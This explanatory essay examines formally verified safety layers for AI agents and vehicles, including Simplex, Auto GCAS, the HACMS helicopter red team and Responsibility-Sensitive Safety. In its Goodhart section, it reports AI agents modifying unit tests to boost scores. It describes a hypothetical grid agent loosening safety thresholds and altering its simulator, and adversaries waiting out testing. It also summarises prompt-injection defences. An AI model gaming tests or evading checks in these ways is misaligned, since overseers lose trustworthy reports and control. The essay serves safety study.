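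Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because it depends only on the match between the specification and the running software. This is true of the theorem, but deployed software may have an unmodelled route to the outside world. A more capable model is more likely to find that route, so the same gap becomes more dangerous as models improve. Moon and Varshney recommend combining the verified layer with a sandbox, an operating-system mechanism that separately restricts what the program can reach.

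### Narrow and wide interfaces

The strength of the guarantee also depends on which actions the interface offers. If the agent can only read files in one folder, the policy describes nearly everything it can do. Even if the model has worked out how to transfer money, the interface gives it no way to do so.

Many coding agents have a general-purpose shell, which runs any command the model writes. Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest of the eleven coding agents that *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines, passes the model's action directly to a function that runs it as a separate process. Engineers could prove that such an agent uses only the approved tool, "shell", but the proof would be equally valid for a command that lists the files in a folder and one that deletes them or sends them to a stranger. A useful policy would have to predict the effects of each command before it runs, and no general procedure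 can do this for arbitrary programs. Any real limit therefore has to come from the sandbox, which the proof does not cover.

An interface can allow more than its individual actions suggest. Suppose a designer replaces the shell with two actions that seem harmless, one that edits files in the workspace and one that runs the project's tests. Because tests are programs, the agent can write any program into a test file and run it, so the two actions together amount to a shell. Designers have to judge the actions in combination, and even the narrowest useful interface for a programming agent may have to run unverified code.

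Free text is also hard to constrain. A policy in this framework can refer only to typed actions, their inputs, the events at the boundary and the state of the system. It can require that an email go to an approved customer, but not that the email be true, because "your payment has arrived" is the same text whether or not the payment has arrived. Moon and Varshney therefore place truthfulness, deception and manipulation outside the scope of their method. An email can also carry far more hidden information than the braking car's choice between coasting and accelerating.

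Designers can sometimes restrict an agent's actions so that they don't have to check whether its messages are true. For payment confirmations, they could offer the model an action that takes only an account number, and have the framework look up the payment and fill in a standard message. The model could then no longer send a false confirmation through that action, but it also could not explain to the customer why a payment was late.

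### Other designs for checking an agent's actions

Two other designs verify the rules that an agent's actions must satisfy. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a checking function from a request in ordinary language, then proves that the function meets conditions also written by a language model. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) lets developers write permissions in a special language. A program written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, then checks every tool call.

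| Design | What the proof covers | How the checker gets its information | Trusted items outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | Every sequence of typed actions | Code converts the model's text into a typed action | The policy, and the absence of other routes to the outside world |
| VeriGuard | The checking function meets its stated conditions | A language model reads the agent's text and extracts the relevant details | The stated conditions and the extraction |
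| Agenra | Important parts of the checker follow the permissions, including usage limits | The framework looks up stored values and records where they came from | The permissions, the tools, the surrounding Python code, and the absence of other routes |

VeriGuard's weak point is the extraction. Miculicich and colleagues give their policy writer an example in which the agent must email two people, one identified by an address and the other only by name, but the extracted list contains addresses for both. If the mail program later used a different address for the second person, the verified function would have approved the wrong address without checking the one that received the message.

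On Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents, VeriGuard stopped every attack with each of four language models. Without a defence, about half or more of the attacks succeeded on average. Formal verification does not seem to explain this result, because when VeriGuard's components were added one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before verification was added. A simpler defence that asked a language model whether each action complied also stopped every attack, but VeriGuard interfered measurably less with legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4, agents under attack completed 85 per cent of their tasks with VeriGuard and 68 per cent with the simpler defence, compared with nearly 100 per cent when there was no attack.

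Results also depended on how the system responded to a violation. Ending the task stopped every attack but left every task unfinished. Warning the agent and asking for a new plan preserved most of the work, but 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded because nothing blocked an agent that went ahead anyway. Warning the agent and blocking the offending tool call stopped every attack and let agents complete 63 per cent of their tasks.

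Agenra handles the details of an action more strictly. In its main example, an agent has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice, and may try only once. A document may contain an attacker's instructions to send the full report or use another address. The agent fills in the message by naming stored values, which the framework retrieves, instead of copying in the report or address itself. It therefore cannot present the full report as the public summary. The framework allows the message only if its contents are public and the address came from a designated directory.

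These rules still allow the agent to send Alice any public text, including text unrelated to the report. Shivakumar and colleagues add a rule that the text must come from the program that removes confidential fields. An attacker's record still passes if it has been through this program, until a further rule requires the program's input to be the original report. The checker enforces each rule correctly, but a person has to notice which rule is missing.

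Agenra also tests for policies that are safe only because they permit nothing useful. It searches all sequences of tool calls up to a chosen length, using a finite model of how the tools may respond. If it finds no forbidden sequence, it looks for one that completes the task, and it labels the policy "vacuous" if there is none.

When an agent can use up its permissions, widening one can take away something the agent could do before, which doesn't happen with ordinary envelopes. Suppose an agent has a single-use permission to delete file B, followed by one to delete file A, and the framework always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If a developer extends the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B, though it can now delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues use Lean to check whether a change preserves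 every sequence of calls that a task needs. They wrote 51 test changes, and the checks approved all 21 that preserved the required sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. Approval does not establish that a change is safe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one message to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second message.

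## Safety layers in deployed systems

Engineers were running software they could not verify inside simpler safety layers long before anyone tried this with language models. Some of these systems have been in service for years, and engineers can use their records to test assumptions built into simulations. Few of the layers came with a complete proof, and the evidence for most of them combines proof, testing and experience.

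### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, in which a decision module can switch from a complex, unverified controller to a verified backup called the safety controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines the safety controller by its recoverable states. If it takes over in one of these states, it keeps the system within acceptable limits from then on. The decision module therefore has to switch before the system leaves these states. In the original design, engineers certify the safety controller and the decision module before deployment, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains.

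Remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and advanced avionics have used Simplex, according to *S3A* (2012). These uses show that the design is practical, but not whether it has prevented accidents.

The original guarantee covers little beyond faults in the complex controller. Both trusted parts must run in every control cycle, so if an operating system fault crashes either one, the machine can become unsafe even though the proof about the safety controller is correct. Spare copies protect against a broken computer but not against a design error, which every copy shares. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes Simplex as a response to this problem, since its two controllers use different methods and are less likely to fail together.

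### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the unverified controller is a fighter pilot. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to the military aviation site Fighter Sweep, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

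A rough calculation shows how late the recovery can begin. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees at a constant 300 m/s, takes one second to roll level, and can then curve upwards with an acceleration of 40 m/s². It loses 212 metres of height during the roll. The pull-up follows an arc with a radius of 300²/40 = 2,250 metres, so the aircraft loses another 2,250 × (1 − cos 45°), or 659 metres. The recovery must therefore begin at least 871 metres above the ground. In a 20-degree dive, 238 metres would be enough. As with the braking car, the pilot can do anything until the backup manoeuvre is the only safe option left.

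*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep, and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

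The case for putting the system into service rested on flight tests. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure by the autumn of 2010. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the formula for trials without a failure gives a failure rate below about 0.2 per cent. That is good evidence for a system that rescues people who would otherwise probably die. It falls far short of the standard that Hobbs and colleagues cite for commercial aviation, where the most serious failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, a rate that no affordable series of test flights could establish.

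#### Aircraft saved

Before the system entered service, the US Air Force expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of its F-16s, DefenceTalk reported. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but its figure is close to the laboratory's.

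The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground. These crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 deaths. A count of rescues cannot confirm the 98 per cent estimate, because the success rate also depends on how often the system was running and failed. Even twelve successes in twelve emergencies would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system works more than about 78 per cent of the time.

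#### Unwanted interventions and the pilot's override

Fighter Sweep reports that an older system, which only warned the pilot, gave nuisance alarms. False alarms matter more when the system can take the controls, because an unnecessary climb could spoil an attack or bring the aircraft close to another in its formation. Test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on it not intervening needlessly. Problems still appeared in service, and Air Force Reserve Command describes tests of the fixes. The published tallies include rescues but not unwanted climbs, so they do not show how much the system limits pilots' freedom.

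Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, as Defence Blog notes. This suits a layer that protects people from their own lapses, but it violates the theorem's assumption that the action taken always lies inside the envelope of permitted actions. Auto GCAS can protect an unconscious pilot, but it cannot stop one who is determined to fly into the ground. A safety layer for an untrusted AI could not let the AI override it.

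#### Crashes it did not prevent

Auto GCAS's recovery manoeuvre only works if the aircraft can still fly, and the system is not designed to prevent crashes caused by power failures or bird strikes. An F-16 crashed in South Korea in 2023 after a partial loss of power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Another crashed in Michigan in September 2026 after a possible bird strike, and the pilot ejected (Greet, 2026, *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting*).

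Other crashes involved aircraft without Auto GCAS. In 2001 a test pilot and a photographer died in an F-16 that flew into the ground, and a later commander of the test squadron said the system could have saved them. Some older F-16s need new computer cards to run it. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and then asked the US Air Force to speed up its Auto GCAS upgrade. The two countries were still testing the software in October, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

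One fatal crash is harder to classify. In April 2018 a pilot in the Thunderbirds display team lost consciousness during a practice and crashed about five seconds later, after starting to move the controls again about one second before impact. The summary of the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to the physical effects of the manoeuvre and does not mention Auto GCAS. The crash counts as a failure of Auto GCAS only if the system was installed and active on the aircraft.

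The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Israel has ordered it for its F-16s at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

### A helicopter under attack

No pilot has ever tried to defeat Auto GCAS, but DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired professional hackers to attack the safety layer in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One of this "red team's" targets was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

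*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers rebuilt a helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs a separate flight computer. The original version ran all its functions together on Linux, and in 2013 a red team broke into it so thoroughly that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. The engineers first moved everything into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the verified seL4 kernel. This added no security, but it let them split the software into isolated parts with only a few narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4. They left the camera software on Linux as a compromise between the effort and benefits of rewriting it, and relied on seL4 to contain any flaws.

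seL4 doesn't examine what a program is trying to do. It enforces a fixed list of what each part of the system may read, write and send. The camera software can run any instructions it likes inside its own part, including an attacker's, and still cannot write to the memory of the flight controls. This is a very permissive envelope with a hard boundary.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer. DARPA reports that two test pilots were on board. The red team had all the code and documentation, access to all external communications, and full administrator rights on the camera's virtual machine. The team compromised some subsystems but could not escape from the virtual machine or affect the safe operation of the aircraft. From the virtual machine, it could at most send false data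 to the mission manager, which checked the data before using them.

Giving the attackers so much access made the test stronger, because the result did not depend on the camera software being hard to break into. They still had no authority to send flight commands, and the test was whether they could acquire it.

The proofs covered the most important boundary but not the whole helicopter.

| Part of the system | What researchers had established |
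|---|---|
| The seL4 kernel, about 10,000 lines of code | Machine-checked proofs that the code follows its specification and enforces limits on reading and writing |
| The program that sets up each part's permissions | A proof for a precise model of the program, but not for its code |
| Code for communication between parts | Proofs for one kind of communication, but not for all |
| Mission manager, ground communications and encryption | Protection against certain programming errors through a special language, but no general proof of correct behaviour |
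| Network software | Careful programming in ordinary C |
| Security of the complete system | An informal argument that connects the other results |

Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the researchers proved several system-wide properties, including protection against messages that lack proper authentication. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is more cautious about the overall argument but describes a complete system-level theorem as feasible. The red team's failure is useful evidence about the unproved links, since a mistake in any of them might have let the attackers through.

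For a quadcopter with the same basic layout, the researchers assumed strong encryption and did not analyze radio jamming or attacks that flood the link to the ground station. The kernel's secrecy proof also excludes leaks through timing. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that threatens drones protected only by the HACMS approach or only by a run-time monitor.

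DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2021 and invited participants to attack it. The seL4 developers announced that the kernel's security had held. This was another favourable result, but the test was short and only the drone was at stake. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported an initial integration of seL4 with its mission software for autonomous aircraft, which includes modules for autonomous behaviour and collision avoidance. The kernel can isolate such a module from the rest of the software, but this does not establish that the module steers well.

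### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety on the road

A car shares the road with drivers it does not control, whereas a helicopter can fly on without its camera and an F-16 usually has empty sky above it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, limits which actions by other drivers the car has to allow for. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS aims to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

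For a car that follows another, the minimum distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the car in front. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers if it accelerates at *a* throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at *b*. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking at *B*, the hardest braking that the rule allows for.

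The result depends heavily on these assumptions. In the table, both cars travel at 20 m/s, *a* is 2 m/s² and *b* is 5 m/s².

| Response time (s) | Hardest braking by the front car (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 49.4 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 50.6 |
| 1 | Unlimited: it stops dead | 69.4 |

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that send some of their computing to remote computers. If offloading added 0.2 seconds to a one-second response time, the car's minimum safe distance would increase by 6.2 metres.

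A similar rule sets the minimum distance to the side. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, so a car may drive beside or close behind another car in a different lane. RSS does not otherwise restrict the planner, the software that chooses the route and speed. Once a situation becomes dangerous, the car must make a "proper response", such as braking at *b* or harder.

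#### What other drivers have to do

The machine-checked proofs in *Slow Down, Move Over* rely on assumptions about how other people behave. When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, for example, the safe distance assumes that both will brake, so a car that follows the rule perfectly can still crash if the other driver keeps going. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) makes the general point that everyone in the scenario must meet certain constraints for the proof to work.

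*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends this limit, arguing that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour, and that avoiding every situation in which somebody else could hit it is neither possible nor sensible. A car that allowed for every physically possible manoeuvre by others could hardly join a busy road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that human drivers constantly make assumptions about each other. RSS turns these assumptions into explicit numbers, which people can debate and adjust to local driving habits.

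A designer can also satisfy the rule by assuming too low a value for the front car's maximum braking. In the table, a car can follow 8 metres closer if the designer assumes a maximum of 6 m/s² instead of 8 m/s². Both distances have valid proofs, but the proofs don't establish which is safe enough, because that depends on how people really brake.

Suppose the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, with the rear car 44.4 metres behind. Even if the rear car holds its speed during its one-second response, it needs 60 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s², so it will crash without having broken the distance rule. Braking at 9 m/s², it would need only 42.2 metres. Under another RSS rule, a car in this situation should avoid an accident by a different manoeuvre if that manoeuvre is safe. This can reduce the harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid a crash.

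Another objection is that a safe response may be unpleasant. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS, 2022) acknowledges that proper responses can be "quite harsh" in terms of comfort and fuel use. If a car often braked suddenly, its passengers might prefer less cautious settings. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) also describes roads without collisions as a "utopia" that would require every road user to follow the rules, so RSS guarantees the least in the mixed traffic that self-driving cars have to handle first.

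The RSS formula also takes distances and speeds as given. If the car's vision system fails to detect a lorry, the checker treats the road as empty and approves full speed. The proof therefore covers the driving rule but leaves the sensors, the braking hardware and other people's behaviour in the trusted base. It also doesn't show how many crashes the rule prevents on real roads. *Synergistic Simplex* extends the Simplex idea to perception failures by letting learned perception cooperate with a simpler safety component.

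### From vehicles to broader AI

The vehicle layers work because a few measurements are enough to recognize danger. Height, speed and angle determine when a jet has to pull up, and distance and speed determine when a car has to brake. Engineers have tested the equations for this motion far more thoroughly than any model of how a society responds to an AI system's advice. The seL4 proofs depend instead on a precise model of how a processor handles memory, but people designed the processor to behave that way.

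Each system also has a safe state and a short list of ways to reach it. The jet climbs, the car stops, and the helicopter continues without its camera. An AI agent that negotiates contracts or runs a laboratory may have no such state. Stopping halfway through a transaction can itself cause a loss, and nobody can recall a message after someone has acted on it.

The untrusted components were also unlike a capable AI with goals of its own. Most pilots want to avoid the ground, and a faulty controller does not look for weaknesses in its decision module. The HACMS red team did look for weaknesses, and its failure to exploit any is the best evidence here about an intelligent opponent. But the attackers were human, had limited time and started in a part of the system with no authority to fly. An AI pilot would have that authority from the start. seL4 could prevent it from rewriting the other software,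 but limiting its flight commands would take a second layer like Auto GCAS, without the pilot's override.

Hobbs and colleagues favour safety layers but write that these layers should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller and not replace it. When the main controller is a fighter pilot, that confidence comes from the pilot's years of training and a shared interest in landing safely.

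## Optimization against errors in the model and the specification

Most fighter pilots stay well above the height at which Auto GCAS takes control, so a small error in its terrain map would rarely affect them. But an optimizer that gains something by flying low would be affected by it at the first badly mapped hill. A safety proof covers every permitted choice in the modelled world, but the harm a modelling error causes in the real world also depends on which permitted choices the optimizer makes.

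### A wet road

The braking car's envelope assumes that the car can always brake at 5 m/s². Suppose rain reduces this to 3 m/s², and the designers left rain out of the world model. At 20 m/s, the envelope lets the car accelerate until the gap is down to 42.81 metres. A car that accelerates there for 0.1 seconds is then travelling at 20.2 m/s with 40.80 metres left. It brakes as hard as it can and hits the obstacle at

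√(20.2² − 2 × 3 × 40.80) ≈ 12.8 m/s,

or 46 km/h.

Stopping from 20 m/s on the wet road takes 20²/(2 × 3), or 66.7 metres. A driver who always starts braking before that point never discovers the error. Suppose human drivers brake later than this on one approach in 1,000, whatever the weather, and the road is wet on one approach in ten. They then crash on one approach in 10,000. An optimizer rewarded for saving time brakes at the last permitted moment on every approach, because this saves more than a second each time. It crashes whenever the road is wet, or on one approach in ten. The envelope and the error are the same for both, but the optimizer crashes 1,000 times as often. An engineer who estimated the optimizer's risk from records of human driving would underestimate it by the same factor.

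A monitor that compares the car's braking with the model would detect the wet road as soon as the car braked. By then the gap would be about 42 metres, 25 metres less than the car needs to stop. The monitor helps only if the car tests its brakes earlier, while the gap is still more than 66.7 metres. The specification has to require this test, since it doesn't help the optimizer save time.

### Searching until a plan passes

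The car's optimizer runs into the error because the most rewarding permitted actions lie at the edge of the envelope. A search through many plans can also find errors scattered at random. Suppose an AI system searches for a plan to run a city's reservoirs, and the specification allows at most a 1 per cent chance of a flood. Every plan it considers actually carries a 2 per cent chance, but the world model, which is good but imperfect, estimates the risk at below 1 per cent for one plan in 1,000.

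If engineers check a single plan, the chance that it wrongly passes is 0.1 per cent. If the system tries 1,000 plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 63 per cent. With 10,000 plans, at least one is almost certain to wrongly pass. The verifier works correctly in every case, because each proof is correct for the model.

Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 plans are safe and pass. About ten unsafe plans also pass, so a passing plan picked at random has a 9 per cent chance of being unsafe. But the unsafe plans may be the cheapest, because they leave out whatever makes the others safe. An optimizer that picks the cheapest plan would then choose an unsafe one every time.

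This is a case of the optimizer's curse. When people choose the option with the best estimate, they tend to choose one whose estimate is too good. Goodhart's law is the more general observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of it, which tend to appear in turn as optimization gets stronger:

- Regressional: selection favours options with lucky errors, as in the search for reservoir plans.
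- Causal: the optimizer changes the measure without changing what it stood for, like someone who warms a thermometer instead of the room.
- Extremal: the measure and the goal agree in ordinary conditions but separate in extreme ones.
- Adversarial: an agent with other goals exploits the measure.

Tests may not reveal the adversarial form. An adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over, and an adversary that arises from the system's own optimization does not appear until that optimization is strong enough. Good results with a weak optimizer are therefore poor evidence that an envelope is adequate for a stronger optimizer, even though the proof covers both.

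Learning systems have exploited both models and graders. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes simulated creatures that learned to swim or walk by gaining free energy from errors in how the simulator handled collisions and rounded its calculations. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites a recent report of AI agents that modified unit tests, which check whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores.

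Marklund and colleagues also imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Guaranteed safe designs keep the world model and the verifier out of the optimizer's reach, which would prevent the agent from altering the simulator. They would prevent it from loosening the thresholds only if the world model covered the damage that the shutdowns avert.

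### What the specification leaves out

A specification can also fail by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI system that optimizes a proxy that covers only some of the qualities people care about, where all the qualities compete for limited resources. If the system settles into a final state, every quality missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise a quality in the proxy, and score higher.

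Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and limited attention and space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

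| State of the site | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| After moderate optimization | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| After full optimization | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| After full optimization, with diversity kept at 5 or more | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 0 | 17.2 |

Moderate optimization improves the site, but further optimization makes it worse than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that optimization eventually caused a loss whichever two of the four qualities they used as the proxy. In the last row, a safety envelope protects diversity. The envelope works and the result is better than without it, but the optimizer still reduces well-being to zero because nothing protects it.

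The loss in this example is limited because no quality can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, if gains in some qualities cannot make up for an unlimited loss in another, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes overall value below any given level, provided an omitted quality can fall far enough. They show that people can avoid this, at least in theory, by revising the proxy at regular intervals.

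Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe for an optimizer that understands its environment perfectly. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold, which they set above what the optimizer would achieve with an arbitrary goal and no higher than what an untrained system achieves. An untrained robot falls over and does little damage, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

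*D*/*p*

bits of information about what its designers want. Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. *D* measures how far the threshold lies above the result of optimizing an arbitrary goal.

With a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary-goal result of 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a small file. But Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be impractically large, because describing even one safe outcome could take terabytes, and people would need to list perhaps millions or billions of them in case most proved unattainable.

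Their theorem also applies to yes-or-no specifications, so making a specification fully satisfiable is not enough to avoid its conclusion. But it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A second version lets people generalize within groups of similar outcomes, though not between groups. Real specifications generalize much further. For example, the single sentence "The tank must not overflow" rules out countless outcomes. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect short specifications to fail under strong optimization, but not a usable estimate of how long an adequate one must be.

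Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that, because of Goodhart's law, a specification may need to be "highly accurate", especially if the AI system is good at planning. One of the main attractions of a safety envelope is that designers can replace the optimizer with a stronger one without redoing the proof. However, they may then need better evidence that the specification and the model are right.

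Conservative assumptions are a partial remedy. If the car's designers assume braking at 3 m/s² on every road, the optimizer can drive at the assumed limit in the rain without crashing. It will still crash on ice, where braking is even weaker. A safety margin protects only against errors smaller than the margin, so the designers have to know roughly how large the errors might be.

### Can anyone build a good enough model?

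Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that this knowledge is unavailable for the most serious risks. A proof applies to a mathematical description of the world, and nobody has a complete description of a city street, let alone a society. No manufacturer has a proof that its self-driving car could never crash, even though such a proof would be worth a great deal of money.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, for instance as a set of possible models, so that a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so regulators can challenge them. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that people can state assumptions that are both true and strong enough to prove anything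 useful.

They also reply that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But proving safety is harder than causing a disaster. The proof has to cover every way a disaster could happen, in advance, with a model that people can audit, while an AI needs to understand only one way and can correct its mistakes as it goes.

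#### The case of dangerous DNA

The difficulty depends heavily on the specification, as an example from biology shows. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one application, an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not yet know what all human DNA does. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

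Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. They would infer these facts from data and allow for uncertainty.

But they also list an easier task, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the machine only has to compare letters, and the proof needs no model of the human body. Such a list gives no protection against a new pathogen that an AI system has designed to differ from everything on it. Designers could instead permit only sequences known to be harmless, which would stop new pathogens and most new research. The proof is feasible in both cases because the specification doesn't require predicting whether a new sequence would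 be harmful.

#### Holes in the model

In the discussion under the Open Agency post, one commenter warned that any optimizer strong enough to find the required policy would be "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". davidad described one way an AI might do this. It could infer from the best theory in the world model that the real world must behave differently, and exploit the difference. He would have people patch such holes while they consolidate existing science. His intuition is that there are few of them, because the available data don't settle most unknown physics, even for a very capable reasoner. That argument concerns fundamental physics, but a model of traffic or of an economy leaves out far more, and much of what it omits is easy to learn by observation.

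davidad says that he used to criticize similar proposals on the grounds that a map is not the territory. He now thinks people can plausibly make good enough maps, but probably only with sets of models that represent Knightian uncertainty.

Other commenters doubted that anyone could carry out the verification. Under *A list of core AI safety problems*, one pointed out that a realistic world model has too many states and actions to check individually. Engineers must either leave some out or merge similar ones, and the result then depends on how well they merged them. Dalrymple replied that a method can merge states and still produce a bound that is certainly correct for the original model. If the bound is too loose to justify using the policy, the policy stays in its sealed environment and the outcome is "a flop rather than a foom" (a failed project rather than a runaway AI). He agreed that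 existing methods would not scale well and called the framework for building world models the hard part.

His reply is convincing about the calculation, because a loose bound causes a rejection. But this does not protect against errors in the model. The wet road makes the bound wrong without making it loose, so the car passes its check and crashes.

A proof also has to describe the machine that people use. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer cannot easily confirm that the device on the bench has the circuits the proof describes, with no defects or hidden additions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. They propose building larger systems from simple verified parts that reveal tampering, which would replace some inspections with trust in the manufacturer of those parts.

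Critics and proponents agree about much of the near term. Critics expect formal verification to keep improving software for cars, spacecraft and power plants. Dalrymple and colleagues say that verified cybersecurity, location limits on AI chips and remote off-switches could be feasible and useful even if their most ambitious plans are not. The two sides disagree about how far these methods extend beyond systems that people designed to be predictable.

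### When proofs are cheap

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described proofs of even simple software properties as very burdensome because they needed highly specialized labour. That burden has fallen quickly. By 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, and language models wrote most of the PocketFlow proof. This progress weakens the objection that nobody could find the proofs, at least for software and small physical models. When proofs take less labour, it also becomes practical to recertify a policy after each retraining.

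A theorem prover can show that the envelope is safe if the car brakes at 5 m/s², and repeat the proof for any other figure, but only measurements can show which figure is right. By the formula for trials without a failure, engineers would need about 37,000 test stops, all at 5 m/s² or better, to show that weaker braking occurs on fewer than one stop in 10,000. Those stops would also have to cover the roads and weather the optimizer will drive in.

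Proofs can make such tests more useful by showing engineers what to measure. The stopping distance is *v*²/2*b*, where *b* is the braking rate, so engineers know how the guarantee depends on *b*. They can ignore the color of the car because it does not appear in the formula.

Proofs that are easy to produce also introduce a new risk. If an AI system may adjust the specification or the model until a proof succeeds, it is searching for anything that passes, like the system with 10,000 reservoir plans. It may settle on a false assumption or a vacuous specification. People can reduce this risk by finalizing the model and the specification before the proof search begins, and by having someone other than the AI system write them.

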